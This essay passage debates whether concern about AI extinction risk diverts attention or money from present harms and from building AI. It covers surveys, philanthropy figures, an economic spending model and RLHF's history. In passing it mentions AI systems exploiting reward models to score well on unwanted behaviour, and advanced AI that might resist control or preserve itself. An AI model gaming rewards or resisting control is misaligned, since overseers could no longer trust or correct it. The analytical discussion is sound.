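These are small changes after five headlines, and the control group had already lived through a year of news about ChatGPT and extinction. A bigger problem is that participants didn't have to choose between the dangers when rating them. They could give both nine out of ten, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks and asked about support for AI policy, but their article concentrates on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more careful claim than the one in the article's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

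Even a perfect survey of individuals could not show what happens to agendas, budgets and laws. Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for one hearing on AI and holds it on extinction instead of on software that screens job applicants. Voters may be just as worried about biased hiring as before, so a survey would find no distraction, even though the committee had passed over hiring software to discuss extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

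### The case from finite attention

Critics have a stronger case about institutions. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between them. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole field can shift its focus at once. Making extinction a global priority therefore lowers the priority of something else. The paper compares the risk from AI with that of an asteroid strike, a known existential risk. Governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because it is improbable and the money would come out of more pressing problems such as climate change.

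Richards and colleagues also describe how rules meant to reduce existential risk could interfere with work on other AI problems. A ban on publishing powerful models openly might help prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also hamper efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies. Requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about existential risk might take time away from checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they think some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, is useful now, but they object to ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

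All this is sensible, but it does not show that attention to extinction displaces work on AI's present harms. A legislature that makes time for extinction risk might drop a bill on farm subsidies instead of one on AI. Legislators who hire staff to understand AI because they fear a catastrophe can also have those staff work on deepfakes.

Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing extinction may weaken work on known harms, but not the reverse. They offer no evidence for this, and their own premise suggests otherwise. If a government has room for only one AI law this year and passes one on deepfakes, it can't pass one on catastrophic risk. Some people who worry about extinction already make a similar complaint. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the politics of AI ethics has made the word "safety" repellent to the Trump administration,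 so officials are slow to listen to warnings about extinction.

### Laws, grants and searches in 2023

Whether attention to extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms therefore depends on particular governments and budgets. On this question, Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald, who looked at five kinds of evidence at the end of 2023, about six months after the statement on extinction made the subject famous. Grunewald did not think any of the five was conclusive by itself. Grunewald worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction.

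The first was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as weak evidence of crowding out, because an international summit will naturally take up global dangers. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

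Funders did not stop supporting work on AI's present harms either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. But grants take months to arrange, so these might not yet have reflected a change in funders' priorities in mid-2023.

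Critics of AI's present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and three of them, including the linguist Emily Bender, saw a sudden jump around the time extinction was in the news. Grunewald found the comparison with environmentalism less informative. Concern about climate change might have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but rich countries had brought their air pollution under control before they began to care much about the climate.

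The remaining evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. Grunewald estimated how interest in existential risk affects searches for topics such as algorithmic bias, using a simple causal model in which general interest in AI drives both. For ten of 14 topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Grunewald made little of the fall for "AI ethics", although its margin of error (−0.24 to −0.02) excludes zero and the topic is as close as any of the 14 to the subject of the dispute.

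These numbers are too unreliable to support either side. The model works only if general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both kinds of search. If a televised hearing covered both bias and extinction, searches for both would rise, and the model would attribute the rise in bias searches to interest in extinction. Grunewald said the model was not accurate. The model also implied that interest in existential risk reduced searches for Paul Christiano, even though he researches that risk.

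### What has happened since

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a prominent critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument himself. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, he said that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his comment, which separates the opinions of individuals from the coalitions that lobby for policies. He says that the distraction he worried about has not happened in either case. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they are mostly unwilling to work together. His change of mind carries some weight because he has no obvious reason to flatter the people who warn of extinction, but he was giving a judgement without counting anything.

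The British House of Lords said early on that fears about AI's threat to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. The Lords added, however, that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

Journalists also kept writing about present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage in 27 countries and found more concern about tangible risks that people already face than about superintelligence. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news stories with research papers and found that misinformation and misuse were more prominent in the news. Both studies came out before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation led CNN, PBS and the BBC to cover extinction risk, so coverage may have changed since.

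Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, while concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction has attracted too little interest to take much attention from other problems, at least among the public.

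Researchers who study extinction seldom work with those who study bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 about both. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields.

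The almost equal totals make it hard to believe that safety research has displaced ethics research. But they are summed over six years, and "safety" here includes much ordinary work on making systems robust. The division is also less complete than the 83 per cent suggests, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had published work that touched both fields. Roytburg and Miller think the distraction argument is one of the tensions that keep the camps apart, but they decline to judge whether it is true. Co-authorship data can't settle that, because they don't record who lost a grant to the other camp. Testing it would require following individual funders over several years to see whether those that began funding work on extinction risk cut their support for work on bias.

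### Worry is cheaper than working time

Very little of this carries over to the question of whether worry about extinction distracts from building better tools. People can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but working time, computing power and money are limited. An engineer who spends a day testing a model for dangerous behaviour cannot spend that day making it faster.

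The research also leaves out investors and the researchers who work on making AI more capable. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's benefits, and participants rated AI as more capable of bringing them about than of causing a catastrophe. That might reassure Huang, who thinks alarm reduces public support for the industry, but it doesn't show where investors put their money. Roytburg and Miller excluded nearly 96,000 papers that were not about safety or ethics, including those on making AI more capable, so they can't tell whether safety work draws talent away from capability work.

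The debate over present harms gives one reason to be warier of the claim that worry about extinction distracts from building better tools. For years, critics argued that because attention is finite, talk of extinction must be taking it from bias and surveillance. Researchers who looked for this effect mostly did not find it. AI builders make the same argument about engineers and investment, but they have not yet tested it.

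### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

The most plausible part of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues criticised concerned executives who want to regulate themselves, and critics returned to the subject in September 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote on X that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Within a week, Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for a slowdown.

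Lennard asked why three billionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She argued that, whatever they believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued in October that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand. On Democracy Now!, Gebru called the result "regulatory capture" because companies that police themselves can avoid liability under existing laws.

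Coxon had already denied the simplest version of this charge. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives tone down their fears for the press, which is the opposite of what they would do if the fears were marketing. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns equity in OpenAI, and stands to profit if warnings of doom raise the value of AI companies in general. But if money had been his motive, he would have stayed at Anthropic until his shares began to vest.

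Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and a company would not ordinarily want investors to hear this.

The insiders are probably sincere, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, agrees. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what people at the labs believe. But he thinks a decade of warnings about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone says AI will kill everyone. A sincere warning can still enrich a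 company, even if the person giving it doesn't intend that.

Marcus's claim depends on the warnings having brought in the money, but he gives no evidence that they did. Lennard, who is as suspicious of the companies as Marcus is, notes that AI shares fell in the days after Coxon's resignation. A few days of share prices prove very little, but the fall counts slightly against Marcus's claim.

Gebru has a better case. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). The standards are voluntary, so within a month an alarm about the end of humanity had led to companies promising to regulate themselves, which is very close to what Gebru describes.

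However, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were at the White House too. Huang had called existential fears a distraction that same month, so executives evidently like voluntary standards whether or not they talk about extinction. Coxon's warning also led Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would cost the companies far more than any lawsuit under existing law. Alarm seems to make politicians want to act on AI, and the companies then compete with everyone else to shape what they do. The companies may well win, but they would have the same lobbyists if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

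Lennard's remark about timing weakens her argument. By September 2026, leading figures in AI had been warning of extinction for more than three years. During that time, campaigns against data centres and classroom AI grew strong enough for her to see a consensus forming, so if the warnings were meant to distract people from such issues, they have failed.

Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story has a similar difficulty, since the earlier warnings he mentions came from Bostrom, a philosopher, and Hawking, a physicist. He is more persuasive about expertise, where he says journalists assumed that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do to the world. Coxon is a good source on what his colleagues believe, but much less of an authority on whether they are right. The same goes for Huang and LeCun, who also make the technology and say there is nothing to fear.

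## How much is spent on risk work, and how much would be worth spending?

Builders who say that worry about extinction takes money and talent away from AI seldom say how much. The public figures are patchy, but they show that risk work is small compared with the AI industry, and that it takes people away from AI development more than it takes money.

### Money

The clearest figures come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (finding and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million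 in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Grantees will probably spend less in 2026 than the headline figure suggests, because a commitment often covers several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems in check, will receive more than $70 million over two years. These figures also cover only one donor. They leave out other philanthropists, government testing institutes, the AI companies' own safety budgets, and the safety money that went into American election campaigns in 2026 (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately, and those passed $150 million in 2026. A billion dollars a year is a usable round figure for philanthropy, but it is almost certainly too low for risk work as a whole.

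### People and papers

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and roughly 500 worked on policy, forecasting or campaigns. This estimate adds up staff numbers for 115 organisations, mostly taken from their websites. It leaves out academics who study safety outside these organisations, as well as many Chinese groups. It also includes some people at broad institutes who spend most of their time on other subjects.

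The estimate is weakest on the AI companies. It includes 25 people at OpenAI, whereas the columnist Parmy Olson counted about 200 there six months later in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Across four companies, she counted about 373 people working on AI safety, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. Hiring is unlikely to explain the whole difference at OpenAI. The two counts probably define safety differently, since a company's safety staff may include people who work on everyday chatbot misuse and not on extinction risk.

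Counts of research papers also depend on how safety is defined. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent (1,282 papers) in 2025. Silva counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability in another category. *Brainrot* (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords and put the share at about 12 per cent for leading AI conferences in 2025. Neither count includes research that companies keep private or publish only on their websites.

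Even Silva's narrower count includes very little work directly about catastrophe. Of 2,182 safety papers over the six years, 72 per cent were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 dealt with control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva mainly objects that safety research ignores harm to Black people, but the count also matters to anyone who wants to move these researchers to "better tools", because most of them already study how current models behave.

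### If all of it went into building

Suppose all the money and researchers now devoted to AI risk went into building AI instead. Companies don't report their spending on AI development separately, and any total depends on whether it includes data centres that also serve customers. One very low figure is the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023, early in the boom. An extra $1 billion would have increased that by 4 per cent. If AI development now costs $100 billion a year, the same money would add 1 per cent, and if it costs $400 billion, a quarter of 1 per cent.

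These gains are small compared with how fast the industry is growing anyway. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year. A budget growing at that rate gains 1 per cent in about two and a half days and 4 per cent in about ten. Giving the whole billion to builders would bring their spending forward by roughly one to ten days.

Risk work takes up a larger share of people than of money. If all the safety staff Olson counted moved to other work at the same four companies, the rest of the workforce would grow by 3.5 per cent. If the 600 technical researchers in the other estimate joined them, the increase would be about 9 per cent, although this counts some people twice. Leaving out every other AI company makes the increase look too big, while counting sales staff as builders makes it look too small. The figure for papers is similar.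 If the safety papers of 2025 had been on other subjects, the conferences would have had about 7 per cent more non-safety papers.

A critic can fairly object that averages mislead because risk work attracts unusually able people. Many of the fellowships that train researchers for the field accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Some of the movement away from building is deliberate. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries "to compete for top talent", and it thinks many people now at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting safety projects of their own. If each of the 373 company staff were as productive as five average colleagues, moving them to other work would be equivalent to a 17.5 per cent increase in staff, rather than 3.5 per cent. Nobody has measured whether five is close to the true figure.

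Not all of this talent would otherwise be building AI, though. Coefficient also gave $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Recruiting a number theorist this way takes more talent from mathematics than from AI development.

The money spent on risk work would mostly have gone elsewhere too. Coefficient's other large causes are global health and the welfare of farm animals, and its donors would probably spend more on those if they stopped worrying about extinction. In 2026 Coefficient promised $1 billion to GiveWell, a charity that looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that an organisation like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

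But Coefficient's grants pay for engineers and computing power that AI builders also want, so money from outside the industry can still take scarce people from it. Some of the money also comes from the AI boom. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and other big safety donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Smith cites an estimate that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Funding for risk work therefore depends partly on the AI industry's success, and a crash would leave both risk researchers and AI companies with less to spend.

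### The price of a 1 per cent risk

Even a small amount of spending is wasted if it achieves nothing. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure measures how much money people will give up to avoid small risks of death. If each of 100 people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life.

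By this reasoning, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000). But very few measures remove a risk completely, so the table shows the value of removing only part of it, with the payment spread over ten years.

| Spending lowers a 1% risk to | Value per person | Per year for ten years | Share of yearly GDP per person |
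|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 11.8% |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $5,000 | 5.9% |
| 0.9% | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.99% | $1,000 | $100 | 0.12% |
| 0.999% | $100 | $10 | 0.01% |

Work on AI risk would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk to justify spending 1 per cent of GDP on it every year for a decade. If it removed only a thousandth, it would be worth spending $10 per person a year.

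### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) models this question, starting with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it infected, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. Most of that cost was lost output, not purchases, so the closest equivalent for AI might be delayed products.

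In the simplest version of the model, the share of income to spend, *s*, follows from three numbers:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, which Jones cautiously guesses is 0.01. He sets the risk at 1 per cent and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 1.8 per cent of GDP.

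The full model adds diminishing returns. In the main case, there is a single 1 per cent chance of extinction, ten years from now. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. This case gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year until the danger arrives. Halving the risk lowers the figure to 8.3 per cent, and so does halving the value of a life. The figure is 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 per cent if people care about one future generation as large as the present population.

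These shares look too large for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, a decade of spending lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. The likely reason is that the model includes the protection from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. Including the full cost changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten would. The right share would then be 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk and 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk. For a 1 per cent risk it would be zero, the same result Jones finds for a 0.1 per cent risk.

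Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk from between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked. These runs have the same problem with costs, so the true share of zeros should be higher. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and should be at least 1 per cent of American GDP. That is more than $310 billion a year, about 300 times Coefficient's billion.

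When the full cost is counted, the optimal spending in the model is zero for a 1 per cent risk and more than $2.5 trillion a year for a 5 per cent risk. A result that changes this much with the risk estimate is a poor guide to an actual budget. The model also assumes that money can always buy more protection, whereas Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

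A more modest calculation suits the amounts donors actually spend. At $10 million a life, $1 billion is worth spending if it saves at least 100 lives on average. Counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Under Jones's main assumptions, the first billion lowers it by only about one in nine million, which is too little. But extinction would kill all eight billion people in the world, so the same reduction saves about 900 lives on average when everyone is counted. That is about $1.1 million a life, well below the $10 million limit.

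All of this depends on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody knows. Jones has no data on it, so he guesses how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and varies that guess widely. The size of the risk is only slightly better known.

### What experts say about the odds

Jones takes his evidence on the probability from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those invited. The median answer was 5 per cent when they asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10 per cent when they asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI. The averages were above 10 per cent. The second outcome is a narrower case of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording alone can double the answer.

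Like the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, this one combined extinction with a lasting loss of power, which people might survive. The percentages in both are therefore too high to use directly in a calculation that counts each death as a $10 million loss.

Other surveys had even fewer respondents. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) emailed 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers and offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work. Only 120 took part, or 1.5 per cent. They rated existential risks as less likely than other AI risks, such as economic instability or loss of privacy, but more damaging if they happened. A separate group of 400 American voters showed the same pattern, but rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did. When so few people respond, those who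 do may be unusually worried, or unusually keen to dismiss the risks.

Experts also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 per cent, and LeCun puts it below 1 per cent. To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and received 111 replies (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). The respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

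People in the first cluster also knew less about safety research. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is a central step in the argument that a misaligned AI would seek power. Some respondents knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of these, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

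Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It could equally be that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. Field's experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Participants read one of four passages, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news story that did not mention extinction, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good explanation should have changed their opinions more, though a single short passage is a weak test.

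Only 17 per cent of the survey's respondents agreed with a statement close to the builders' complaint, that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Respondents from industry rejected it even more firmly than safety researchers did, although there were fewer than 20 of them. Of all respondents, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so a good number apparently hold both views.

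### Pascal's mugging

Some critics reject the method of multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) called worry about unfriendly AI a kind of foolishness that afflicts only the very intelligent, and attributed it to a fallacy known as Pascal's mugging. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God.

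In the story, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return double the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him and refuses. The mugger then promises more and more, pointing out that Pascal must admit some tiny chance that the mugger is honest. If the wallet holds $100 and Pascal puts that chance at one in a trillion, a person who always multiplies rewards by probabilities would have to hand over the wallet for any promise above $100 trillion.

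Evans thought that people who worry about AI use the same trick on wealthy donors. In his view, they concede that the chance of disaster is small, then count billions of imaginary future people to make their research seem worth funding. He also suspected that they enjoyed seeing themselves as saviours of mankind and liked the income.

His objection doesn't work against Jones. A mugger can always raise his offer, but Jones values each life at $10 million and, in his main case, gives no weight to people who haven't been born. When the risk is low enough, the best amount to spend in his model is zero. Acting on a 5 per cent risk, or even a 1 per cent one, is also normal, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Someone who thinks 5 per cent is much too high has reason to dispute the estimate, but not the reasoning that follows from it.

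Evans has a better point about the chance that a particular donation prevents extinction, which is far smaller than the chance of extinction itself. The break-even chance for $1 billion was one in 3.4 million. Road-safety officials also work with very small probabilities, but they can count crashes before and after they change a junction. Nobody can count extinctions, so a donor who claims to have lowered the risk by one in a million is relying on judgement. That is a reason for caution, but $1 billion of research could plausibly have an effect of that size, so the case for funding it is not yet a Pascal's mugging.

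The objection applies fully when the spending is worthwhile only if future people are counted. Suppose a donor expects ten quadrillion people to live in the future and values each life at $10 million. Spending $1 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 trillion. No evidence could distinguish such a small reduction from no effect, or from a very slight increase in risk. With probabilities this small, the result depends on how many future people the donor assumes, and almost any project can be made to look worth the money.

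Berger described his organisation's early interest in AI to Smith in terms that Evans would recognise: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". Whether that was a Pascal's mugging depends on how low a probability he meant. Evans also complained that AI risk was diverting philanthropy from more deserving causes, and noted that GiveWell refused to endorse any of the organisations working on it. Coefficient began as GiveWell Labs and now funds both GiveWell's programmes and AI safety, so it does face the choice Evans described. But building better AI was not among the causes Evans wanted donors to support instead.

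## Has research on catastrophic risk produced better tools?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that helped turn large language models into assistants that ordinary people could use. Several of the researchers who developed it were worried that future AI systems would pursue the wrong goals. RLHF is therefore the main counterexample to the assumption that effort spent on risk does not contribute to building better tools.

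### How people train a model by comparing its answers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. This works well when the scoring rule is easy to write down, as in a video game. Writing one for scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer is much harder, and a program that maximises a crude substitute may do something its makers never wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people define the goal by choosing between examples.

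They worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor read a short description of the task, watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. It scored each moment of a clip, added up the scores, and turned the totals for the two clips, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a probability:

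P(person prefers clip 1) = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. When the reward model gave a low probability to the clip the contractor had chosen, training changed its scores to raise that probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

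The first program then practised using scores from the reward model, while contractors continued to compare new clips. The new comparisons mattered because a program can exploit a reward model's weaknesses to earn high scores for behaviour that nobody would like. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the program did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how to write a reward for that task by hand.

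### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to language. GPT-3, its large 2020 model, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained it in three stages and called the result InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers from about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, the language model was trained on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

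The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 was first given a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT also made up information less often, in 21 per cent of its answers compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

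The retraining took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. This is close to a direct test of the builders' assumption, since a lab compared alignment work with ordinary scaling and got a better product from alignment. The researchers had chosen and instructed the contractors who judged the results, and these contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. But a separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

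InstructGPT was a better tool in that it was more reliable and useful, but it wasn't more capable. It did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that AI researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training. InstructGPT also didn't recognize its own limits, which Bundy wanted machines to do. When the researchers asked it why people should eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

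It wasn't clearly safer either. It usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Making a model follow its user's intentions helps with misalignment, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to build a weapon, and it may make the model more useful to them.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a stronger model trained with human feedback to hold a conversation. It became the most successful AI product up to then.

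### Why did they do it?

Christiano and colleagues gave both practical and long-term reasons for their work in their 2017 paper. They began by saying that a way to teach complex goals would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. In the next paragraph, they said that the difficulty of specifying goals was behind recent concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that their method could be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a co-author.

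InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they wanted methods that would also work for future AI systems, and that worse alignment failures might come in the longer term. But they preferred to fix the models they had instead of "focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist", and they admitted that this left out problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They summed up their motive as wanting language models to do more good by doing what people want, a goal that doesn't depend on worry about catastrophic risk.

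Paul Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team before leaving to do more theoretical work, and Filan (2021) interviewed him about why advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains that he never expected human feedback to be enough for very powerful systems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what such systems do. He had better methods in mind, but most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he worked on the simple version to get people to take the harder problems seriously.

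So concern about long-term risk was a motive, and for Christiano the main one, but that doesn't show the method depended on it. Researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years, and the 2017 paper lists more than a dozen earlier examples, some of which used nearly the same approach on simpler tasks. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to make them work better for a particular use. Christiano thinks someone was certain to use RLHF eventually. He believed that a team under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning expert, had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway.

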